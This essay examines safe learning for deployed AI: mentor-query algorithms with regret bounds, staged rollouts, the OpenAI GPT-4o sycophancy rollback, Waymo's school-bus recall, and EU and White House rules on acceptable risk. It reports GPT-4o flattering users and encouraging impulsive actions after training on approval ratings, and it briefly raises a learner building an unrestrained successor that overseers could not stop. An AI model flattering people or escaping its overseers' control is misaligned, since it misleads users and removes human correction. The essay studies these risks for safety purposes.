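*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem for a learner with no safe fallback. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If it tries one, it has an even chance of being stuck with low reward, and if it tries neither, it gives up the high reward.

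The usual guarantees in learning theory avoid the problem of irreparable errors by requiring an environment that has no traps or one that resets, as Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Some guarantees compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current state, so a robot that has destroyed itself meets the standard because it can no longer do any better. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

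### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues (2024) let the learner ask a mentor for help. The mentor is a person or trusted system that shows what it would do in the current situation. In each round *t*, the learner sees an input *x_t* and either takes an action *y_t* or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(*x_t*, *y_t*) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. "Catastrophe" is their term for an irreparable error.

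The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product of these payoffs. In a sum, a good round can make up for a bad one. In a product, a single payoff of zero makes the total zero, whatever happens in the other rounds. The regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the learner's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy. If the mentor would get through the year with probability 99% and the learner with probability 97%, the regret is 0.02.

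The aim is for total expected regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the learner asks about a shrinking share of cases. Risk accumulates during any run, but the total can be lower for a longer run because *T* is the length the designer plans for. The designer sets the learner's caution to match, so a learner built for a million decisions takes less risk in each than one built for a thousand.

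The learner never observes the payoffs, because in life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This assumption means that if the learner faces case *x* and copies what the mentor did in case *x′*, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between the cases. With *L* = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the copied action is at most one percentage point riskier than the mentor's own choice. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot of similar density and position. Without such an assumption, the smallest mistake could be fatal. The learner would then have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut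 and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the mentor follows a fairly simple policy.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make learning safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks the mentor about a vanishing share of cases, there are situations in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly avoid.

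In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many equal sections. Each section has one action with no risk and one risky action. The risky action's risk is zero at the section's edges and rises to a small peak in the middle, as steeply as the local generalization assumption permits. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating that assumption. The system therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer about one section.

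Suppose the learner makes a million decisions, there are 10,000 sections, and *L* is 1. If it asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. About half the guesses are wrong, so it makes about 450,000 risky decisions. Their average risk is only one in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 75,000.

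The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of decisions. With a million sections, the peaks would be so low that the same learner would avoid catastrophe about 88% of the time. The result holds even if the learner is given *L* and all the inputs in advance.

### Limiting both the number of mistakes and their cost

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as the number of decisions grows. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that policies in the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. Rules such as "raise the alarm if blood pressure falls below some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can raise the alarm for the patient with the higher pressure and not for the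 one with the lower. They also assume that inputs are spread out enough that nobody can keep presenting the hardest cases. If the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the inputs can come in any order, even one chosen to cause mistakes.

Under these conditions, the learner can combine an algorithm called Hedge with a rule for asking about unfamiliar cases.

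The Hedge algorithm starts with equal weight on many candidate policies. In a random sample of rounds, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and proposes its action. Candidates that often disagree with the mentor soon have little weight and are rarely drawn, which limits how many proposals differ from the mentor's choice. But Hedge does not limit how dangerous a wrong proposal can be.

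The rule for when to ask the mentor provides that limit. Before acting, the learner looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is too different from the current one, the learner asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. If that action is wrong, the earlier case was still similar enough for local generalization to cap the added risk.

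The designer chooses a small number ε. With inputs described by *n* numbers, or dimensions, the learner makes about *T*ε mistakes and asks when the nearest suitable case is more than ε^(1/*n*) away. Multiplying the number of mistakes by this distance gives a regret of about *T*ε^(1+1/*n*). Plaut and colleagues set ε = *T*^(−2*n*/(2*n*+1)), so the regret is about *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the share of cases in which the learner asks is about *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). The table shows the results for a million decisions, with *L* = 1 and ignoring other constants and logarithms.

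| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Greatest added risk per mistake | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| Share of decisions on which the learner asks | 10% | 72% |

The guarantee is useful in one dimension but nearly worthless in ten. Covering a line of length one with points a tenth of a unit apart takes about ten points, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length one takes about ten billion. The learner therefore has to treat quite distant cases as familiar or ask almost every time, and in ten dimensions it does a good deal of both. By these formulas, reducing the regret to 0.01 and the questions to 10% in ten dimensions would take 10^42 decisions.

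The regret bounds are worst-case, so a regret of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such systems would cause a catastrophe. A real system might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The hospital's alert system might use ten or more measurements, and a scan contains millions of pixels. Fewer dimensions may matter if the risk depends on only a few features, and the learner needs only a way to measure how similar two cases are. Even with three dimensions, though, regret would be about 0.14 and the learner would ask questions on 37% of decisions. A hospital has years of recorded cases, and Plaut and colleagues (2025) suggest that starting with a set of such cases could improve these figures considerably, because the learner would no longer have to ask about every kind of case.

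### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. The learner and the mentor are also evaluated on the same sequence of inputs, although an agent's actions often determine what it faces next. Plaut and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2025. The learner now has to earn rewards in an environment that never resets and has infinitely many possible situations, some of which it can never leave.

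The learner's regret is measured by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the learner. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the learner's regret includes all the reward it missed afterwards.

The proof has three steps. The first starts with an ordinary algorithm that sees the right answer after every decision, and shows that seeing only a random sample of answers increases its mistakes by a known factor. The second adds the rule for unfamiliar cases, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any learner with this guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the learner has only a small chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor, its expected loss is at most about that chance multiplied by all the reward available in *T* steps.

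The researchers believe this is the first proof that a learner can earn high reward while needing less and less help in an unknown environment of this kind. Over a million steps in one dimension, the learner loses about 3% of the maximum reward and asks for help on about 3% of steps. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 53%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because building its list of candidate policies takes too much computation.

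### Learning without a mentor

When nobody is available to ask, a learner may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this in *Learning When Not to Learn*, where the learner already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each round, it can abstain and get zero, or use that policy and get a reward of at most 1, but the policy could also cause an enormous loss.

Recklessness and extreme caution can both provably fail. If very unusual inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from familiar ones, the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, so it should always abstain.

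Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting on any type of case that has proved harmful. The region's radius grows with the logarithm of the planned number of rounds. The algorithm discovers harm by causing it, but only harm small enough for later rounds to make up for. They acknowledge that every error in their model becomes repairable over a long enough run. This protection is weaker than that of a near-zero budget. It also depends on abstention being harmless, which may not be true in a hospital.

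### Bayesian approaches to unknown dangers

Earlier work on mentors mostly used Bayesian learners, which assign probabilities to possible descriptions of the world and revise them as evidence comes in. These learners can plan ahead and don't need a measure of similarity, but they rely on strong assumptions about what the true world might be.

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. It picks one according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes a planned action only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor might do the same. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the advisor.

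Ignoring constants, the learner would hand over only about 30 decisions to its advisor in about a million steps. But quadrupling the number of hypotheses multiplies that figure by about eight. The true environment must be among the hypotheses and have a finite number of states, and the advisor must never enter a trap and must have some chance of taking the best action. Under these conditions, the learner can become better than its advisor.

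Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow an infinite list of possible descriptions of the world in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their learner takes the most probable descriptions until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best. This makes it avoid novelty, so it asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It asks less and less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

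If the learner is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if its designers couldn't have described the event in advance. This safety guarantee covers events up to a chosen level of complexity and assumes that the learner's list of possible worlds includes the true one. If the list is long enough to make that assumption plausible, the calculations become intractable.

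*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner is built to treat a reward of −*L* as possible too, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of receiving the worst reward from then on is enough to trigger the handover, even if the learner expects a reward of 1 otherwise, since 1 − 2,000 × 0.001 = −1.

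The learner also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to pick up good strategies. Ignoring constants, it does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly 10,000 of a million steps. If *L* is large enough, the learner is never the first to cause an event that a short computer program could recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the *L* required.

No computer can run this learner exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments must show whether an approximation would be safe and useful. The learner also avoids good surprises, such as results beyond anything its mentors could achieve. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

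### Mentors, delays and unrecognised dangers

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the period, a learner with a regret of 0.01 may have a 6% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

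This is a serious problem for the hospital, which uses an alert system because its doctors miss cases. A system that learned to be nearly as safe as those doctors would add little. A slower but more reliable source, such as a specialist or a laboratory test, would make a better mentor. The mentor must also answer the hundred-thousandth question as carefully as the first, and someone has to pay for the answers. If medical knowledge changes, the right answers change too, which violates the assumption in Plaut and colleagues' model that the mentor follows a fixed policy.

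Cohen and Hutter point out that human mentors may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never take themselves. A doctor who only approves or rejects a system's proposals may therefore give less protection than one who makes the decision.

The models also assume that help arrives before the learner has to act. A hospital alert can often wait a few minutes, and a coding agent can wait for hours. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres each second it waits, and it asks for help only once it is already in an unfamiliar situation. It therefore needs a fallback that stays safe until the driver responds, which again requires a known safe policy.

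Recognising unfamiliar cases may be the hardest condition to meet. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner measures distances perfectly, and describe reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. Suppose a learner encounters 10,000 unfamiliar cases over a million decisions and its detector misses 1% of them. The learner then handles 100 of them with no cap on the added risk. If each has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, far above the regret of 0.01 in the table.

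A detector can also miss a danger while working exactly as designed. A rare, deadly form of a disease may look like the common form on every measurement the hospital records. The system would find a close match among its earlier cases and go ahead without asking. Local generalization fails here because two cases that look almost the same need different treatment. Adding a measurement that distinguishes the two forms would make it work again, but the hospital might not learn that it needs one until patients have died.

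### Whether learning in use must cause harm

A system can learn in use without being bound to cause irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues have proved that a learner with a safe enough mentor can bring its total chance of catastrophe close to zero without experimenting on anyone. Some of their results hold even if the inputs change in the worst possible way, whereas the statistical tests for updates mostly require cases that resemble future ones.

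The claim does hold for pure trial and error in an environment with traps, where no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid them. Plaut and colleagues' learner also still makes ordinary mistakes. In one dimension, it departs from its mentor about 100 times in a million decisions, and those departures count against the budget for repairable errors.

For most real systems the question is still open, because nobody has shown that they meet the conditions. The hospital could set its budget for irreparable errors near zero, but it could not yet use the theorems to prove that an alert system with ten or more inputs stays within that budget. It could still adopt the rule of asking about unfamiliar patients, as long as it treats the rule as a precaution and doesn't relax its other limits because of it.

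## The case for widening use in stages

A hospital that can't prove its alert system safe can still limit how many patients an unsafe version reaches. Suppose the maker supplies 100 hospitals like the one in the example, and an update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The update causes about 190 extra misses a week if every hospital receives it, but only about two if one hospital does.

Supporters of staged deployment expect some bad updates to pass every test, so they limit exposure to a new version until it has a track record in real use. The developer must be able to run two versions at once, compare them, and quickly go back to the old one, but it doesn't need to foresee every change or find a mentor.

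### From silent running to full release

In the first stage, called silent running or shadow mode, the new version receives the same patient data as the current one and the maker records its output, but no doctor sees it, so no patient is exposed to its errors. The maker can run this stage in all 100 hospitals at once, covering about 1,900 patients with the condition every week. It could then test an update against a one-point margin in less than two weeks, plus the wait for diagnoses, instead of the three years a single hospital would need.

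Silent running can't show what happens once people act on the output. For example, doctors who get more alarms may start to ignore them. If a silent driving system would have braked where the current one kept going, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new system would have faced. Some systems also can't learn at this stage because they learn from users' responses. Cursor, for instance, can't learn whether users would accept a suggestion they never see.

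The maker therefore releases the new version to a small share of users next and keeps the rest on the old version for comparison. If the results stay within the limits set beforehand, the maker expands the release. If they don't, the system returns to the old version, preferably automatically. A surge of false alarms could trigger an automatic return within hours, but missed cases emerge too slowly to do the same.

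Rolling back to an earlier version restores only the software. A patient for whom the system failed to send an alert is still ill, and someone still has to find any bad notes an agent wrote to its memory or any wrong emails it sent.

### What clinical trials add

Drug developers have worked in stages for decades. In phase 1, they usually give a drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they compare the drug with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. After approval, they run phase 4 studies to look for harms too rare to detect in the earlier phases.

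During a large trial, researchers take interim looks at the results so they can stop early. To keep the repeated looks from producing too many false positives, they set a stopping boundary, which requires stronger evidence at each look than a single 5% test would. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold every time, about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts much stricter, at about 0.0005%, and loosens to about 4% by the last look. The anytime-valid tests described earlier serve the same purpose without a fixed number of looks.

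Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, because a false alarm about harm causes a delay, while missing a real harm leaves patients exposed to it. A maker could similarly halt an expansion on weak evidence of harm and resume it only on strong evidence of safety.

In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee sees the results for each treatment, which are hidden from the sponsor, and recommends whether to continue the trial. AI companies that stage their releases generally judge the results themselves, at a time when they want to ship.

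The comparison with drug trials fails in an important way because a learning system may have changed several times between its first hundred users and its first million. A drug in phase 3 is the same compound as in phase 1, so evidence from the earlier phases still applies. Trial participants have also agreed to take part, which people in the first stage of a software release often have not.

### How fast use may grow

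A run without serious harm can support a limit on the size of the next stage. Suppose each use has an independent chance *p* of a serious event. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

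If the next stage has *m* uses, the expected number of events at that rate is 3*m*/*n*. A maker that will accept at most *B* expected events must therefore keep the stage to

$$m\le\frac{Bn}{3}$$

After 1,000 clean uses, the upper bound is 0.3%.

| | B = 10 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest next stage | 3,333 uses | 333 uses |
| Total uses after that stage | 4,333 | 1,333 |
| Further clean stages before the total passes one million | 5 | 25 |

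With *B* = 1, each stage is a third as large as all earlier use combined. If the true rate were at the upper bound, the chance of at least one event in a given stage would still be 63%.

The rule is more cautious than this suggests, because a dangerous system will probably fail in the first stage and never reach the second. If the rate is one in 1,000, the first 1,000 uses have a 37% chance of passing without an event, and a second stage of 3,333 uses would then produce 3.3 events on average. The expected number of second-stage events is therefore about 1.2, and it is lower at every other rate. Before the first stage starts, a maker that stops at the first event thus faces at most about 0.12*B* expected events in the second stage.

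Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop a fuller version of this idea for self-driving cars. They aim to keep the risk of mishaps acceptable during a rollout while gathering evidence from safe use to justify a larger one. Their method accounts for what an assessor believed before the first journey, and its claims cover only a limited period ahead. An earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), describes the confidence this gives as more moderate than proof that a car is as safe as a good human driver, which nobody can supply before the car is in extensive use.

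When *n* = 0, the formula allows zero uses in the next stage, so the first stage has to rest on prior evidence, such as simulation, silent running or an analysis of how the system could fail. Critics of this approach to self-driving cars object that a developer who relies on a clean record alone cannot justify the first journeys, and that a staged software update has the same problem.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

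The growth limit assumes that all *n* uses are evidence about the system now in use. Suppose the system updated itself after 900 of its 1,000 clean uses. If nobody knows how the update affected the rate of serious events, only the last 100 uses count. The upper bound on that rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3%, and the largest next stage falls to 333 uses with *B* = 10, or 33 with *B* = 1.

The maker can keep some of the earlier evidence if it can show that the update raised the rate by no more than a factor *k*. Each earlier use then counts as 1/*k* of a use, so the formula becomes

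$$n_{\text{effective}}=n_{\text{new}}+\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{k}$$

With *k* = 2, the 1,000 uses count as 100 + 450 = 550. But *k* is hard to establish for rare, severe events because most tests are too small to detect them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a self-driving car's safe record in winter should count when it starts driving in summer. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most one in 10,000. The paper then calculates the lowest confidence, consistent with those beliefs, that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. This is 84.4% after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, and adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example,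 the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levels off.

The car doesn't change in this example, and the researchers leave extending their method to software updates for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises related work that reuses earlier evidence after the vehicle changes, but that work assumes the change was an improvement. We can't take that for granted with a system that learns from live use.

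Frequent updates also leave too little time for the stages. Suppose the hospital system's maker wants to detect a kind of failure the old version never had, such as alerts that go to the wrong ward. It tries each new version in one hospital for a week, then expands as fast as the growth limit allows with *B* = 10. If nothing goes wrong, it can expand to three hospitals in the second week, 13 in the third, 56 in the fourth and all 100 in the fifth. With *B* = 1, full release would take about 22 weeks. A maker that updates weekly would have several versions at different stages at once, or would replace most versions before they reached all 100 hospitals.

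Like approval in advance, staged deployment works better for systems that are updated periodically, with each version locked while its use widens, than for those that change after every patient. The delay from staging matters least for high-traffic, low-stakes products. Cursor's Tab model, for example, gets about 33 million uses in two hours, so evidence about a new version can build up quickly.

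### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model was learning from live use, although OpenAI trained it offline and released it as a new version.

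OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages the update went through. The company first ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model, and safety tests checked mainly whether malicious users could get it to do harm. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

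The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a release to just 1% of them would reach five million people.

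Each check missed the fault for a different reason. None of the automated tests that could block a launch covered sycophancy. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The A/B test measured approval, which is close to what the new training signal had rewarded, and people often approve of agreement. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have given people more confidence in the same wrong conclusion. The growth limit would not have helped either, since it works only if somebody counts the right events.

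OpenAI's explanation also shows a danger in testing changes one at a time. The update combined user ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A short A/B test can't measure whether a person who enjoys one flattering answer would be worse off after a month of them.

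OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and sometimes run an opt-in trial before release. It has published no estimate of how many people the faulty version harmed.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo periodically updates the software that controls its driverless taxis. One update caused them to pass stopped school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children board or get off.

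Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software the company first released on 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus might classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The fault arose when the existing feature acted on the new predictions, which were not faulty by themselves.

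The earlier safety record could not have revealed this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but all of those miles came before the August release.

A gradual rollout might not have revealed the fault either. The first event that Waymo later linked to it took place on 22 September, after broad deployment. Suppose the whole fleet, which drove about two million miles a week, committed two violations a week. A one-week trial in 5% of the cars would then have had about a 90% chance of showing no violations. The trial would have needed about 30 weeks of school term to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

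Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. After testing a fix, the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted more. A letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), lists 19 violations since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. These are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars may not have received it until 17 November.

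Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January 2026 the district's total was 24.

One of these shows how a software fix can work and still not prevent the harm. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Theories of safe learning recommend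 that a system refer doubtful cases to a mentor, as this car did, but the mentor gave the wrong answer. A test of the driving software alone, in a parking lot or anywhere else, would have missed the worker's error.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet established why. It is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't work out whether violations became rarer. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête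 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The district recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's cars accounted for a tiny share. That doesn't show that they were safer around buses, because nobody has published how often they encountered one.

Waymo could have limited exposure by time of day instead of by number of cars. The district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until Waymo had a better fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined because it believed its recent changes were sufficient. The pause would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. The company has accepted limits on its service for other faults. When its cars drove into standing water in 2026, it tightened their weather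 restrictions while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after NHTSA described a fault that could take cars into closed construction zones.

### Harms too rare for a small stage

Small stages are unlikely to reveal rare harms such as road deaths. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

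At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need about two and a half years to cover the required distance, provided no update raised the risk in that time. The 20 August release ran for 11 weeks before the fix began to replace it, so it covered at most 22 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 14 per 100 million miles.

Supporters can answer that a stage limits harm even when nobody detects the fault. If a fault kills one patient in 100,000, a stage of 1,000 patients has a 1% chance of causing a death. But this protection ends when the release expands. The same fault in all 100 hospitals would cause about 100 deaths a year, and an early stage with no deaths would have given no warning. For harms this rare, the maker still needs evidence from outside the rollout, such as simulated cases.

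### Who goes first

Early users may differ from those who come later. Volunteers for an opt-in trial like the one OpenAI proposed are probably more interested in AI than most users and quicker to notice a fault. A teaching hospital may have more staff than other hospitals to catch what an alert system misses. In either case, the first stage would look safer than the full release.

Choosing the first users at random removes much of this bias but leaves little evidence about small groups. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, a random stage of 1,000 includes about 20 of them. If nobody in the stage is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.3% for the stage as a whole but about 14% for patients with kidney disease. The maker can deliberately include more of these patients, or apply the growth limit to each group separately and widen use only as fast as the strictest limit allows.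 Both methods work only for groups the maker has thought of. The season also affects what a stage tests, since a driving system that completed its early stages in July would have met very few school buses.

### One fault in every car

Once a release is complete, any fault in it is present in every copy. Waymo's August release put the same error in more than 3,000 cars, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. According to St-Pierre, the vehicles in the latest inquiry make up nearly three-quarters of those the company owns.

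Staging a release makes it more likely that a common fault appears before it reaches everyone, but the same caution slows repairs. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus fix, and the last of the 12 citations it linked to the fault came on the ninth day. OpenAI sent new hidden instructions to ChatGPT within hours, but without a long trial, so a mistake in them could have reached everyone at once.

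If the old version still suits current conditions, returning to it avoids this dilemma because it already has a record. A maker can keep that option open by leaving a few users on the old version after the main release. In the hospital example, five of the 100 hospitals might wait an extra three months for the update, so that a slow decline at the other 95 would show up in comparison. If the update catches 30 more cases per hospital each year, those five hospitals would together miss about 38 cases during the delay that the update would have caught.

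## Who should set the limit, and by what standard

All five approaches require somebody to choose a number, and although calculation can predict the results of each choice, it can't determine which one is right. A maker that freezes its system has to decide how far the system may drift before a replacement is due, and one that widens use in stages has to decide how many serious events it would accept in the next stage. Approval in advance and statistical tests both need a margin. Even a ban on irreparable errors needs a figure, because "near zero" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

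### Who chooses it today

For medical devices, the maker proposes the limit under ISO 14971 and a regulator reviews it, as with Fibresolve's 10-point margin.

The EU's AI Act also leaves the first judgement to the company that puts a system on the market, which it calls the provider. Its risk management rule, *Article 9* (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to remove or reduce each risk through design "in as far as technically feasible", and to deal with the rest through safeguards, information and training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 contains no figure and does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and any outside body that has to certify the system reviews that judgement.

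Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The hospital's one-point margin would qualify, but so might a ten-point margin if the provider could argue that it suited the purpose.

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, citing what happened when the Commission read the same words narrowly for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let makers weigh costs, and the standard's European edition then instructed them to ignore economic considerations. An industry group for device certification bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop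 reducing risk". Some consultants advised makers to keep weighing costs but put the analysis in a separate document.

"Technically feasible" is milder than "as far as possible", but it still doesn't mention cost or specify when a provider can stop. The maker of the alert system could always collect another 10,000 test cases. Article 9 helps a little by limiting the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Technical standards may eventually supply more detail, but many are still in preparation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 9 won't bind makers of medical AI until August 2028.

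*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that an organisation, such as a hospital, takes on the provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose. The hospital would then have to judge the risk of a model that its supplier could retrain at any time, and it might have no contract that obliges the supplier to hand over the necessary documents. The paper recommends making the supply of those documents a condition of purchase.

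### The White House accord

Companies mostly set their own limits for general-purpose models. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the other three layers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

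The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

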